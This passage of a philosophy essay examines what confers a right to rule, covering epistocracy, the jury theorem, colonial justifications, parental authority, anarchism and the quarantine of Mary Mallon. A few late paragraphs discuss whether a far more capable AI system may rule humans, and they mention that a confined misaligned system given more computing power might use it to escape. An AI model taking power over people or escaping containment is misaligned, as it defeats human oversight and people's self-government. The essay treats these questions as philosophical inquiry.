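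Education is a harder case for Estlund, because he grants that any reasonable person would expect a well-educated population to govern itself better. But it doesn't follow that the educated part of a population would govern better than the whole. Graduates might be disproportionately rich or white, and share prejudices that cancel out the benefits of their education. Giving extra votes only to a representative sample of graduates could correct for this, but those graduates might still be more racist than other people in ways that nobody can measure, or have some fault that nobody has thought of. Estlund imagines them being more sexually frustrated and therefore ruling with an irrational puritanism. Some of these suspicions are far-fetched, but southern American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

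If a mere suspicion is enough to rule out a system of government, it may rule out all of them. Mulligan argues that such objections are fatal to democracy too, and *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that they fail to block every form of rule by the knowledgeable. Brennan points out that a reasonable person could also suspect adults of sharing a bias against children, such as a willingness to leave them large public debts, yet nearly everyone accepts a minimum voting age. Estlund acknowledges that excluding children is an important challenge to his argument.

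His best reply is probably that equal voting doesn't require anyone to accept that somebody else is wiser, whereas an examination requires this of everyone who fails it. That is a real difference between democracy and rule by experts, but it does not explain why a clever sixteen-year-old cannot vote. His requirement that the justification be acceptable to every qualified view may also be too strict. But people who reject it still have to explain how knowledge gives someone a right to rule.

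### One expert against 101 voters

Experts also might not decide better. Suppose a town faces a series of yes-or-no questions with correct answers, such as whether a bridge is safe. One expert is right 80 per cent of the time. Each of 101 voters is right only 55 per cent of the time, but their mistakes are independent.

A majority needs 51 correct votes. The probability of getting exactly *k* correct votes is C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101 − *k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. Adding this up for every *k* from 51 to 101 gives about 0.84. The majority is therefore more likely to be right than the expert, although each voter alone is much less likely to be right than he is. This is an example of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

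| Who decides | Correct answers in 100 |
|---|---|
| The expert alone | 80 |
| A majority of the 101 voters, judging independently | 84 |
| The 101 voters with one vote each, and the expert with six | 89 |
| A majority of the 101 voters, if they all copy one newspaper on half the questions | 70 |
| A majority of 51 voters, judging independently | 76 |

The six-vote arrangement does best, which supports Mill, but only if the town already knows how reliable everyone is. The newspaper example shows that correlated errors make the majority less reliable. The newspaper is right 55 per cent of the time, so each voter who copies it is as reliable as before. But when all 101 voters copy it, their votes carry no more information than one, and the majority is right 55 per cent of the time instead of 84. Because they copy it on half the questions, the majority is right about 70 per cent of the time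 overall. If they copied it on more than about 15 per cent of the questions, the expert alone would do better.

Real voters read the same news and talk to one another, so their errors are never fully independent. They may also be worse than chance on some subjects. If each voter were right 45 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only 16 per cent of the time. Brennan cites Caplan, who finds systematic errors in voters' beliefs about economics.

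Aristotle gave a different reason for trusting large groups. People know different things and can pool their knowledge. Estlund compares this to a test on which the best few candidates together would beat the best one alone. But the town could get this benefit by letting everyone speak at a meeting and then having the expert decide.

We can't work out from these figures who has the right to decide about the bridge. Suppose fifty of the voters move away. The majority of the remaining 51 is right 76 per cent of the time, so the expert is now right more often than they are. If accuracy gave a right to rule, he would have gained authority over his neighbours when the fifty left, even though he had learned nothing new and his neighbours hadn't agreed to it. The residents would have a good reason to put him in charge of bridges, but that reason alone wouldn't entitle him to take charge.

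### Inside the circle

John Rawls offered a way to admit that people differ in ability without ranking them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he compared the capacity for moral personality to the property of lying inside a circle. One point may be nearer the centre than another, but both are equally inside. He called this a range property and used it to justify equal rights for everyone who has the minimum capacity.

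Arneson objected that drawing a circle does not explain why distance from the centre doesn't matter. If people have their status because they can reason about justice, one can ask why those who reason better don't have a higher status. The political philosopher Ian Carter tried to answer this in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) by arguing that once people have the minimum capacities, respecting them means treating them as opaque, or declining to grade how well they reason. A bank clerk who made a customer explain her spending plans before letting her withdraw her own money would insult her, even if the plans were foolish.

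On Carter's view, a hospital may still grade surgeons, since a patient's safety depends on their skill. Someone may also check whether a person has the minimum capacities, as a judge does before appointing a guardian. But Carter's view opposes the state grading competent citizens to decide how much their judgement should count. Mill thought that only a fool would take offence at having fewer votes than a wiser person. Carter can explain why someone might reasonably object, since the state would be telling her that it had examined her mind and found it inferior.

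This argument gives a reason to ignore differences above the threshold, which Rawls's circle analogy did not. But a critic who wants to grade people can ask why they are owed opacity, and answering that they have dignity may only restate the claim. The argument will appeal mainly to people who already think competent adults should deal with one another as equals.

### Rulers far abler than anyone

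Differences in ability are easier to ignore when they are small. Estlund notes that Aristotle allowed an exception for someone so much wiser than everybody else that consulting the others could only make his decisions worse. Aristotle thought such a person ought to rule, and that it would be ridiculous for the others to claim authority over him. Nobody like this has ever lived, but an artificial system might one day fit the description.

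On a threshold view, no one would lose moral standing because a system far more capable than humans arrived. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an artificial person would need only roughly the general ability of an ordinary human. A system with a thousand times that ability would then be one person among many, and its extra ability would not give it a right to rule the others.

Adults may rule a seven-year-old because she can't yet run a life safely, which would be true even on an island with no adults. Her parents managed well before the system existed. So even if the system were as far ahead of them as they are of her, that gap in ability wouldn't justify its ruling them.

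The philosopher Daniel Wikler identified a difficulty for this answer in a 1979 article on paternalism towards people with mild learning disabilities. How much ability a person needs depends partly on how complicated her society is. If very able systems filled the world with contracts that no human could understand, ordinary adults might become unable to manage their own affairs. Like Buchanan's man with dyslexia, who could have done well as a hunter, they would have become incompetent because others had chosen an arrangement that suited themselves. The systems would owe these adults simpler contracts or honest help in understanding the existing ones, and would have a poor case for taking over their lives.

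A very large gap in competence also makes expertise harder to use. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's directives lack the value that would justify her authority if working out what they require is no easier for her subjects than judging the matter themselves. It adds that citizens of a diverse society often have no reason to obey experts, or have reason to obey different ones. A beginner who doesn't understand a chess program's moves can still see that it keeps winning, but there is no agreed way to score a government. If a system recommended closing half of a country's hospitals, citizens might be unable to tell whether it was brilliant, mistaken or pursuing some aim of its own.

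In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Sean Donahue grants that an AI system could decide better than any group of humans. He argues that the most popular objections to rule by experts would not apply to it, but that such rule would deprive a people of adequate opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. Citizens who abolish slavery after decades of argument have achieved something they would not have achieved if a machine had abolished it for them. This objection is just as strong however able the machine is, but it can probably be outweighed, since the slaves would rather have been free decades earlier.

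The slaves' case is a good reason to use force against slaveholders, but that reason applies to anyone who could stop them, whether or not they are the wisest. Where nobody is violating anyone's rights, a very able system could offer advice and let people decide whether to follow it. It would need a right to rule only when they rejected the advice, and nothing so far shows that its ability gives it that right.

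### Vitoria on the peoples of the Americas

European empires used the argument from competence to justify their rule. In January 1539, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria lectured at Salamanca on Spain's claim to rule the peoples of the Americas. Vitoria's *The First Relectio* begins with the question of whether those peoples had true dominion before the Spaniards came. Dominion covered both owning property and governing.

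Vitoria's test for dominion was whether a being can be wronged. He thought animals have no dominion because they can't be wronged; a man who keeps a wolf from its prey does the wolf no wrong. Children can be wronged and exist for their own sake, so he thought they can own things before they can reason. A ward's land, for example, belongs to the ward and not to the guardian. The same seemed to him true of people who would never be able to reason, though he left it to lawyers to decide whether they could have dominion under civil law.

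Few people would now accept what he says about wolves. But he separated human beings' right to own from their ability to manage, and he thought the peoples of the Americas had both. They had marriage, magistrates, laws, workshops and trade, all of which require reason. He attributed their apparent dullness to a bad upbringing and remarked that many Spanish peasants were little better than animals.

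Vitoria added that even if the peoples of the Americas were as stupid as the Spaniards claimed, they would still have dominion. Aristotle had written that some people are slaves by nature, but Vitoria denied that this let the intelligent take power over others because of their "superior wisdom", an inference that Estlund named the expert/boss fallacy more than four and a half centuries later.

Near the end of the lecture he was less sure. He considered whether these peoples might be unfit to run a proper state, in which case Spain could govern them for their own good. If all their adults died, he reasoned, Spain could take charge of the children, and so perhaps it could take charge of adults who were no more capable than children. He wrote of this argument, "I dare not affirm it at all, nor do I entirely condemn it." He insisted that such rule must be for the people's benefit and not just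 for Spanish profit.

This argument contradicts his own evidence. He had earlier cited the laws and magistrates of the peoples of the Americas as proof that they could reason, but he now supposes, on the word of people who had lived among them, that they have no proper laws or magistrates. The comparison with orphans is also weaker than it looks, because a child's need for a guardian would not explain why the guardian should be Spain rather than the people in the next valley.

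Vitoria also held that Spain could make war to save people from human sacrifice, or if local rulers blocked peaceful trade or preaching, so both sides could use his lecture. According to *Defending Empire*, those who praised his courage included Sir Travers Twiss, a British lawyer who took a salary to defend King Leopold II's occupation of the Congo.

### Sepúlveda and Las Casas

In 1550 the Spanish crown suspended new conquests and summoned a panel of theologians and lawyers to Valladolid to consider whether such conquests were just. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that the peoples of the Americas were as inferior to Spaniards as children are to adults, and that natural law therefore allowed Spaniards to subdue them by force. He also cited human sacrifice and idolatry as grounds for conquest.

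Bartolomé de las Casas, a former bishop of Chiapas who had spent decades in the Americas, replied that Sepúlveda had the facts wrong, since these peoples had cities, laws and skilled crafts. He also argued that even a wise man may not force an ignorant one to submit to him. The panel never published a verdict.

Las Casas knew the facts far better than Sepúlveda, who had never crossed the Atlantic. But a defence that relies on cities and crafts makes a people's freedom depend on whether their conquerors judge that they meet standards the conquerors chose. A small group of hunters with no buildings might not meet those standards, but Las Casas's argument about the wise man would protect them too.

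### Mill's barbarians and Resolution 1514

In *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign", and that society may never coerce someone merely for her own good. On the same page he excluded children and what he called "backward states of society" from this principle, and said that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. Mill worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

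Mill, in *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, held that the peoples he called barbarous "have no rights as a nation", except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become one as soon as possible. He also said that the ordinary rules of morality between human beings still applied to them. He therefore separated moral standing from self-government, much as the argument from claims and powers does, and used this distinction to defend an empire.

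The separation alone does not justify the empire. Mill also had to show that Indians in particular were unable to govern themselves and that the British were entitled to govern them. His comparison with childhood shows neither. An Indian judge or merchant of fifty was not a child in any relevant sense. The British also had a motive to prolong the guardianship, as the American government did with the tribes it called its wards.

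In December 1960, the United Nations General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, on the independence of colonial countries and peoples, by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France and the United States. The resolution declares that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence. Under trusteeship, preparing a people for independence had been part of the ruler's job, but the General Assembly no longer accepted unfinished preparation as a reason for the ruler to stay.

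When Belgium left the Congo in June 1960, fewer than thirty Congolese had university degrees, and the army mutinied within a week. One could reasonably argue that a few more years of training would have saved lives. But Belgium had controlled Congolese education for half a century, so the shortage was mostly its own doing and a poor reason to trust it with more time. The resolution does not deny that teachers and engineers are useful to a new state, but a former colonial power can send them without governing the country.

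### Needing a guardian

Some people can't manage their own affairs. Suppose that after a stroke a man can no longer understand his bank statements, even with help, and a judge has to appoint someone to look after his savings. His daughter is honest and careful with money. A local accountant, who has never met him, would earn him a better return.

The judge may reasonably appoint the daughter. Her authority would then come from the appointment, just as the sister's authority to make a patient's medical decisions came from the patient's choice. But if the daughter were a gambler, the judge should refuse her, because a guardian has to be competent enough not to ruin the person she looks after. If the man recovers, the daughter has to give him back control of his account, even if she is still the better investor.

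## What does confer authority, and whether the failed grounds succeed together

A judge has to appoint a stroke patient's guardian, but most parents don't need anyone's permission to raise their children. They made the child, live with it, and are usually good enough at looking after it. Perhaps these facts together give parents a right to rule the child, even though none of them does so alone.

*The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists. The philosopher G. E. Moore called wholes of this kind organic unities, because their value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. If grounds for authority combine like this, someone could accept every objection to each of the six grounds on its own and still think a competent maker with custody is entitled to rule.

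### Parents, adopters and kidnappers

Philosophers often test whether a fact matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that fact. Kagan (1988) warned in *The additive fallacy* that such comparisons can mislead, since a fact may matter in one setting and not in another. Comparing whole combinations of facts is safer.

| Who | Made the boy | Has him | Can raise him well | Has the right to raise him |
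|---|---|---|---|---|
| His birth parents, at home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A couple who legally adopted him | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birth parents whose son a kidnapper has taken | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Birth parents who seriously abuse him | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kidnapper who treats him well | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A birth father who gave him up for adoption and later snatches him back | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
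| A stranger who would raise him better | No | No | Yes | Disputed |

Authority over a child requires neither creation nor custody, since the adoptive couple have it without having made the boy, and the kidnapped boy's parents keep it while he is gone. Only competence seems to be necessary, since parents who abuse their son can lose the right to raise him. But the adoptive couple and the kind kidnapper are alike in creation, custody and competence, so something else must explain why only the couple have the right. The father who snatches his son back has all three, as an ordinary father does, and still has no right to keep him, so the three are not enough even together.

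One could reply that he has no right only because the adoptive parents already have it, and that the three facts are enough when nobody has a prior claim. This may be true of newborns. But a shepherd who finds an abandoned baby on a mountain may also feed her, take her home and decide when she sleeps, though he did not make her. In both cases the baby needs somebody, and a willing and capable adult is already there.

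Millum (2010), in *How Do We Acquire Parental Rights?*, explains the difference between the adopters and the kidnapper differently. He thinks people acquire a stake in something in proportion to the work they put into it, and that parents acquire parental rights through the work of raising a child. But the work must be morally permissible, which presumably excludes the kidnapper's. On this theory, the woman who carries a child has by far the largest stake at birth, genes count for almost nothing, and a child can have more than two parents.

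Millum denies that this makes children property, because the rights people can earn through work depend on what they work on. Still, desert is an odd basis for control over a person. A nurse who looks after an unconscious man for ten years deserves thanks and good wages, but not the right to make decisions for him. Parents' work more plausibly matters because the child becomes attached to the people who do it.

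A post on the BMJ blog discusses what follows if a kidnapped child is better off as a result. If a girl has spent ten happy years with her kidnapper, a court should move her carefully and listen to what she wants, but for her sake, not because the kidnapper has earned anything.

Creation might also give authority indirectly, through the duties parents have to a child they bring into the world. Serena Olsaretti compares parents to someone who pushes a non-swimmer into the water and must then be willing to carry out the rescue himself. Gheaus (2021), in *The best available parent*, replies that if a faster swimmer is ready to help, the man who pushed may not hold her back so that he can do his duty, though he may have to pay her for her help. A father may likewise have to support his daughter without any say in her upbringing, as courts often decide when he has abused her.

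### The stranger who would do better

Gheaus thinks the stranger in the table may have the right to raise the child. On her view, one person may control another's life only if the other consents or, when they can't, for their sake. A baby cannot consent, so the right to raise her belongs to whichever willing adult would serve her interests best. If two sisters want to be their severely disabled brother's guardian, we choose the one who would look after him better, even if the other would find the role more fulfilling.

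This is less disruptive than it sounds, because Gheaus applies the principle to the first allocation of a child, not to every later chance of improvement. In the Blog of the APA's *The Best Available Parent* (2026), she says it would be madness to break the bonds formed in pregnancy in search of ideal parents, whom we could rarely identify anyway. The principle matters more when two adults are already fighting over custody. It would also stop parents from shutting out other adults whose company is good for the child.

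Brighouse and Swift (2015), in *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity*, defend a "dual-interest" approach, on which the adults' interests count too. They think raising a child is a unique part of a flourishing life for many people, so a merely adequate parent can have a right to raise one. Matthew Clayton, who also counts adults' interests, points out that democracies give poor judges of policy some control over other people by letting them vote. Gheaus answers that citizens need a vote to share in governing themselves, but an adult can govern herself without raising a child.

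Shields (2022), in *Won't Somebody Please Think of the Parents?*, argues that Gheaus's conclusion does not follow from her premise. If authority over a child must serve the child, it might be enough to give her a good parent rather than the best one. He also sees no good reason to limit the principle to newborns. Without that limit, it would require moving a child from loving parents to slightly better ones whenever she would gain overall, regardless of the loving parents' attachment to her.

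Shields is right that even if a child should be ruled for her own sake, it doesn't follow that whoever would do it best should rule her. But neither side thinks that making or holding a child entitles anyone to rule her for his own benefit. And even if Gheaus is right, a stranger who is sure she would be the better mother may not take a baby from a maternity ward, because somebody has to decide who gets the role and strangers are poor judges of their own merits.

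### All six grounds at once

Suppose a thirty-year-old woman lives with her parents. They made her, they own the house, and they could lock her in it. They are her closest kin, they can nearly always predict what she will choose, and they are much better with money than she is. All six grounds are present, but her parents still have no right to forbid her to marry.

Much the same facts held when she was three and they could put her to bed against her will, but now she can run her own life. The claim that the six facts together give authority over anyone who can't do so would fit most parents, but the shepherd had only one or two of these facts on his side and could still put the baby to bed.

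Parental authority seems to come from the child's need for someone to decide for her, together with a permissible way of taking on the role, such as birth, adoption or appointment by a court. The person must also be competent enough for the role. Because the authority exists to meet the child's need, as Locke thought, it shrinks as the need does. None of this can explain why a government may rule competent adults.

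### If all rule fails

Philosophical anarchists think that nothing confers authority. Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that every responsible adult has a duty to decide for herself what is right. *Content Independence and Political Obligation* (Klosko 2022) quotes his definition of obedience as doing what someone tells you to do because he tells you to do it. A driver who stops at a red light only to avoid a crash is not obeying in this sense. Wolff thought that people should never obey in this sense, except in a community where everybody votes for every law.

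A. John Simmons thinks that only consent can give a state authority, and he objects to existing states because hardly anyone has consented to them. Even an excellent state cannot gain authority over people by benefiting them, just as a gym cannot enrol me and bill me because I need the exercise.

In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), Michael Huemer imagines a man who catches vandals, locks them in his basement and then demands that his neighbours pay him. Most people would call this kidnapping and extortion. Huemer asks why a government may do the same things, and finds no satisfactory answer.

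According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, anarchists of this kind deny that people have political obligations, but they do not hold that the state is necessarily unjustifiable. Murder is wrong whether or not a law forbids it, so they can support a police force that prevents murders.

Rejecting the six grounds does not commit us to anarchism, so avoiding anarchism is no reason to keep one of them. Someone can deny that a king owns his subjects and still think that they owe obedience to a parliament they elected. The harder question is whether any better ground succeeds. Klosko reports that no theory of political obligation is generally accepted, and that the dominant view may now be that there are no such obligations in the traditional sense. Even if that view is correct, Simmons's citizens keep the same moral standing. Nor does the view free children from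 their guardians, because Wolff's argument applies only to people who can take responsibility for their decisions.

### Five accounts of a right to rule

Consent is the simplest account, and the other four try to manage without it.

H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls argued from fair play that if others keep up a scheme that benefits me, and I accept the benefits, I should do my share. Robert Nozick replied with the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system, which each resident runs for a day with music and stories. A man who has enjoyed listening from his window does not have to give up a day when his turn comes, since he never asked for the broadcasts. Supporters of the fair play argument can answer that national defence is much more important than music, but a person can receive even an important benefit without accepting it.

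Jeremy Waldron, in a 1993 article, defended a natural duty to support just institutions, which binds people whether or not they have accepted anything. People who live side by side will quarrel over land and water, and they need a single set of courts to settle their disputes. Simmons had objected that such a duty could not bind a Frenchwoman to France's institutions in particular, because Sweden's are also just. Waldron answered that institutions have a limited range, and that French courts are the ones that settle her disputes. He added that if several just organisations could settle them, she should support the one already established for that purpose.

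On Waldron's account, control therefore helps to decide who has authority, which is uncomfortable if a just state conquers another just state and runs the courts there equally well. He can reply that the inhabitants already had good courts and a duty to support them, but that reply is harder to make after fifty years of the conqueror's rule.

In a 1996 article, Christopher Heath Wellman compared the state to a rescuer. I may take a stranger's car without asking if that is the only way to get a dying man to hospital. Wellman thinks a state may similarly coerce each of us because life without one would be dangerous for everybody. Huemer accepts something like this in an emergency but thinks it justifies very little. In a sinking lifeboat, a man with a gun may force the other passengers to bail out water, but he may not go on to make them give up unhealthy snacks. Wellman's argument fits the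 police and the courts much better than it fits most of what governments do.

Democratic authorisation gives the right to rule to whoever equal citizens choose. It can explain why the losers should accept a result, but not who should have been a citizen. David Estlund adds that the justification must be acceptable to every qualified point of view.

| Account | What it says of a baby | What the ruler must be able to do |
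|---|---|---|
| Consent | She has agreed to nothing, so it gives nobody authority over her | Only what the agreement requires |
| Fair play | She receives benefits without accepting them, so she owes nothing for them | Provide the benefits |
| Natural duty | Institutions must treat her justly, but she cannot yet have a duty to support them | Govern justly and effectively |
| Rescue | Others may protect her without her consent | Carry out the rescue |
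| Democratic authorisation | Others vote, and should count her interests equally | Put the decision into effect |

The last column includes competence and control again, but as conditions a ruler must meet rather than as grounds for a right to rule. A driver needs good eyesight, but having it does not entitle him to drive my car. Similarly, on most of these accounts, a government that can no longer keep order may lose its authority, but an organisation does not gain a right to govern just because it could keep order.

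None of the five grounds gives anyone a right to command a baby. Rescue comes closest, but it permits people to protect her without requiring her to obey. The same holds for any being that cannot understand an order.

The five accounts may also work better together than separately. Fair play might explain why people should help pay for defence, and natural duty why they should help pay for hospitals they will never use. *Authority plurality and anarchist scepticism* argues that Simmons's own work supports plural grounds of authority, and that a state can be legitimate even if some of these grounds do not bind many of its citizens. Combining these accounts is more promising than combining the six failed grounds, because each of the five gives at least some people a reason to accept a ruler, while making someone or guessing what she will say gives her none.

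*On the pluralist critique of authority* also discusses a position it finds in Klosko's work, that people may have a duty to obey the law without owing the government any deference. On this view, a woman should pay her taxes because hospitals need the money, but she need not replace her own judgement with the government's.

### Between ownership and independence

When one party has no right to govern another, somebody else may have that right, or several parties may each have a part of it. It does not follow that the other party should go ungoverned, still less that it should rule, just as a man's failure to prove that he owns a horse does not mean that the horse should have no owner.

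One possibility is trusteeship. South Africa abused its trusteeship in Namibia, but a trusteeship can end properly. New Zealand governed Western Samoa as a United Nations trust territory and left in 1962, after the Samoans had voted for independence.

Guardianship with review does something similar for one person. In England, a court can appoint a deputy to manage the money of someone who can no longer manage it. The deputy usually has to report to a public official every year, and the court can remove him.

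Autonomy can also be partial. The Åland Islands belong to Finland, but their own parliament makes the laws on schools, health care and policing. Finland keeps foreign policy and most of the criminal law. Families make the same kind of division informally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012), parental rights weaken as a child becomes able to decide. A girl of fourteen may therefore choose her friends and clothes while her parents still choose her school.

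Under shared rule, nobody can decide alone. Before American researchers enrol a ten-year-old in a medical study, for example, they usually need both her parents' permission and her own agreement. Gheaus proposes sharing a child's upbringing more widely by giving other adults a right to spend time with her while her parents keep authority. Shields doubts that time with a child can be separated from authority over her. A grandmother who looks after a boy every Sunday will also decide what he eats and whether he may cross the road.

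Emma, the brain emulation, could live under a mixture of these arrangements. She might choose her own work and keep her own beliefs, while an independent tribunal might have to approve any change to her mind and inspectors might check whether she was dangerous. She would then be neither sovereign nor owned. Whether such an arrangement should lead to full independence depends on the being. Most children should become fully independent, but an elephant may need a guardian all its life.

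### Confinement without command

Mary Mallon was a cook in New York who carried typhoid without being ill. In 1907, health officers took her to a hospital on an island. They let her go in 1910, after she promised not to cook again, but laundry work paid less and she returned to kitchens under a false name. In 1915, officials traced an outbreak at a maternity hospital to her. Twenty-five people had fallen ill and two had died. The city confined her on the island until her death 23 years later.

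Mallon mattered as much as anyone she infected. The city could keep her out of kitchens because she endangered others, a reason that doesn't depend on who made her or who was wiser. That danger gave the city no right to choose her religion or make her sew uniforms. It may not even have justified confining her on the island, since the city later knew of hundreds of other healthy carriers and did not lock them up for life.

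In Hohfeld's terms, restraining a dangerous person requires only a liberty to do what would normally violate her claims, while ruling her requires a power to give her new duties. Simmons similarly says that states claim their subjects' obedience, and not just a right to control them like the one zookeepers might have over animals. A lion that escapes its cage has not disobeyed anyone. Mallon did have a duty to keep away from other people's food, but she had it because she could kill people, and she would have had it even if no officer had ever spoken to her.

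Health officers also give orders, such as telling a patient to stay indoors until Tuesday. If she is harmless by Monday, she has a duty to stay the extra day only if the officer has authority on some ground other than the danger she posed. An anarchist could accept that officers may lock in a dangerous patient and still deny that their order itself gives her a duty to stay.

Restraint can easily turn into rule, because whoever confines someone also controls their meals, visitors and letters. They may also exaggerate the danger, especially if they profit from the confinement. So they should have to show evidence of the danger to someone independent, use the mildest method that works, and stop when the danger is over. If tests showed that an AI system would attack power stations once connected to the internet, its developer could keep it offline. But the danger would not entitle the developer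 to make the system write advertisements all day, since the public would be just as safe if it did nothing.

Even when a restriction is justified, the person restricted may also be owed compensation. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He is right to do so, but he still owes the owner for the furniture. Mallon lost her trade for other people's safety, and she had done nothing wrong when officers first took her away. If the city had compensated her for her lost wages, she might never have gone back to cooking.

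The compensation that Bostrom and Shulman suggest for misaligned AI systems could be a debt of this kind. They think the case for it is especially strong if the compensation can wait until intense safety measures are no longer needed, perhaps because capable AI law enforcement exists by then. Waiting would help because what a dangerous system most wants may be unsafe to give it now. A system given more computing power this year might use it to escape, but in twenty years it might be unable to do any harm with it. A system that has attacked nobody is more like Mallon in 1907 than like a convicted burglar, who gets no compensation for his years in prison. Its developers should probably provide the compensation, because they gave it values it did not choose.
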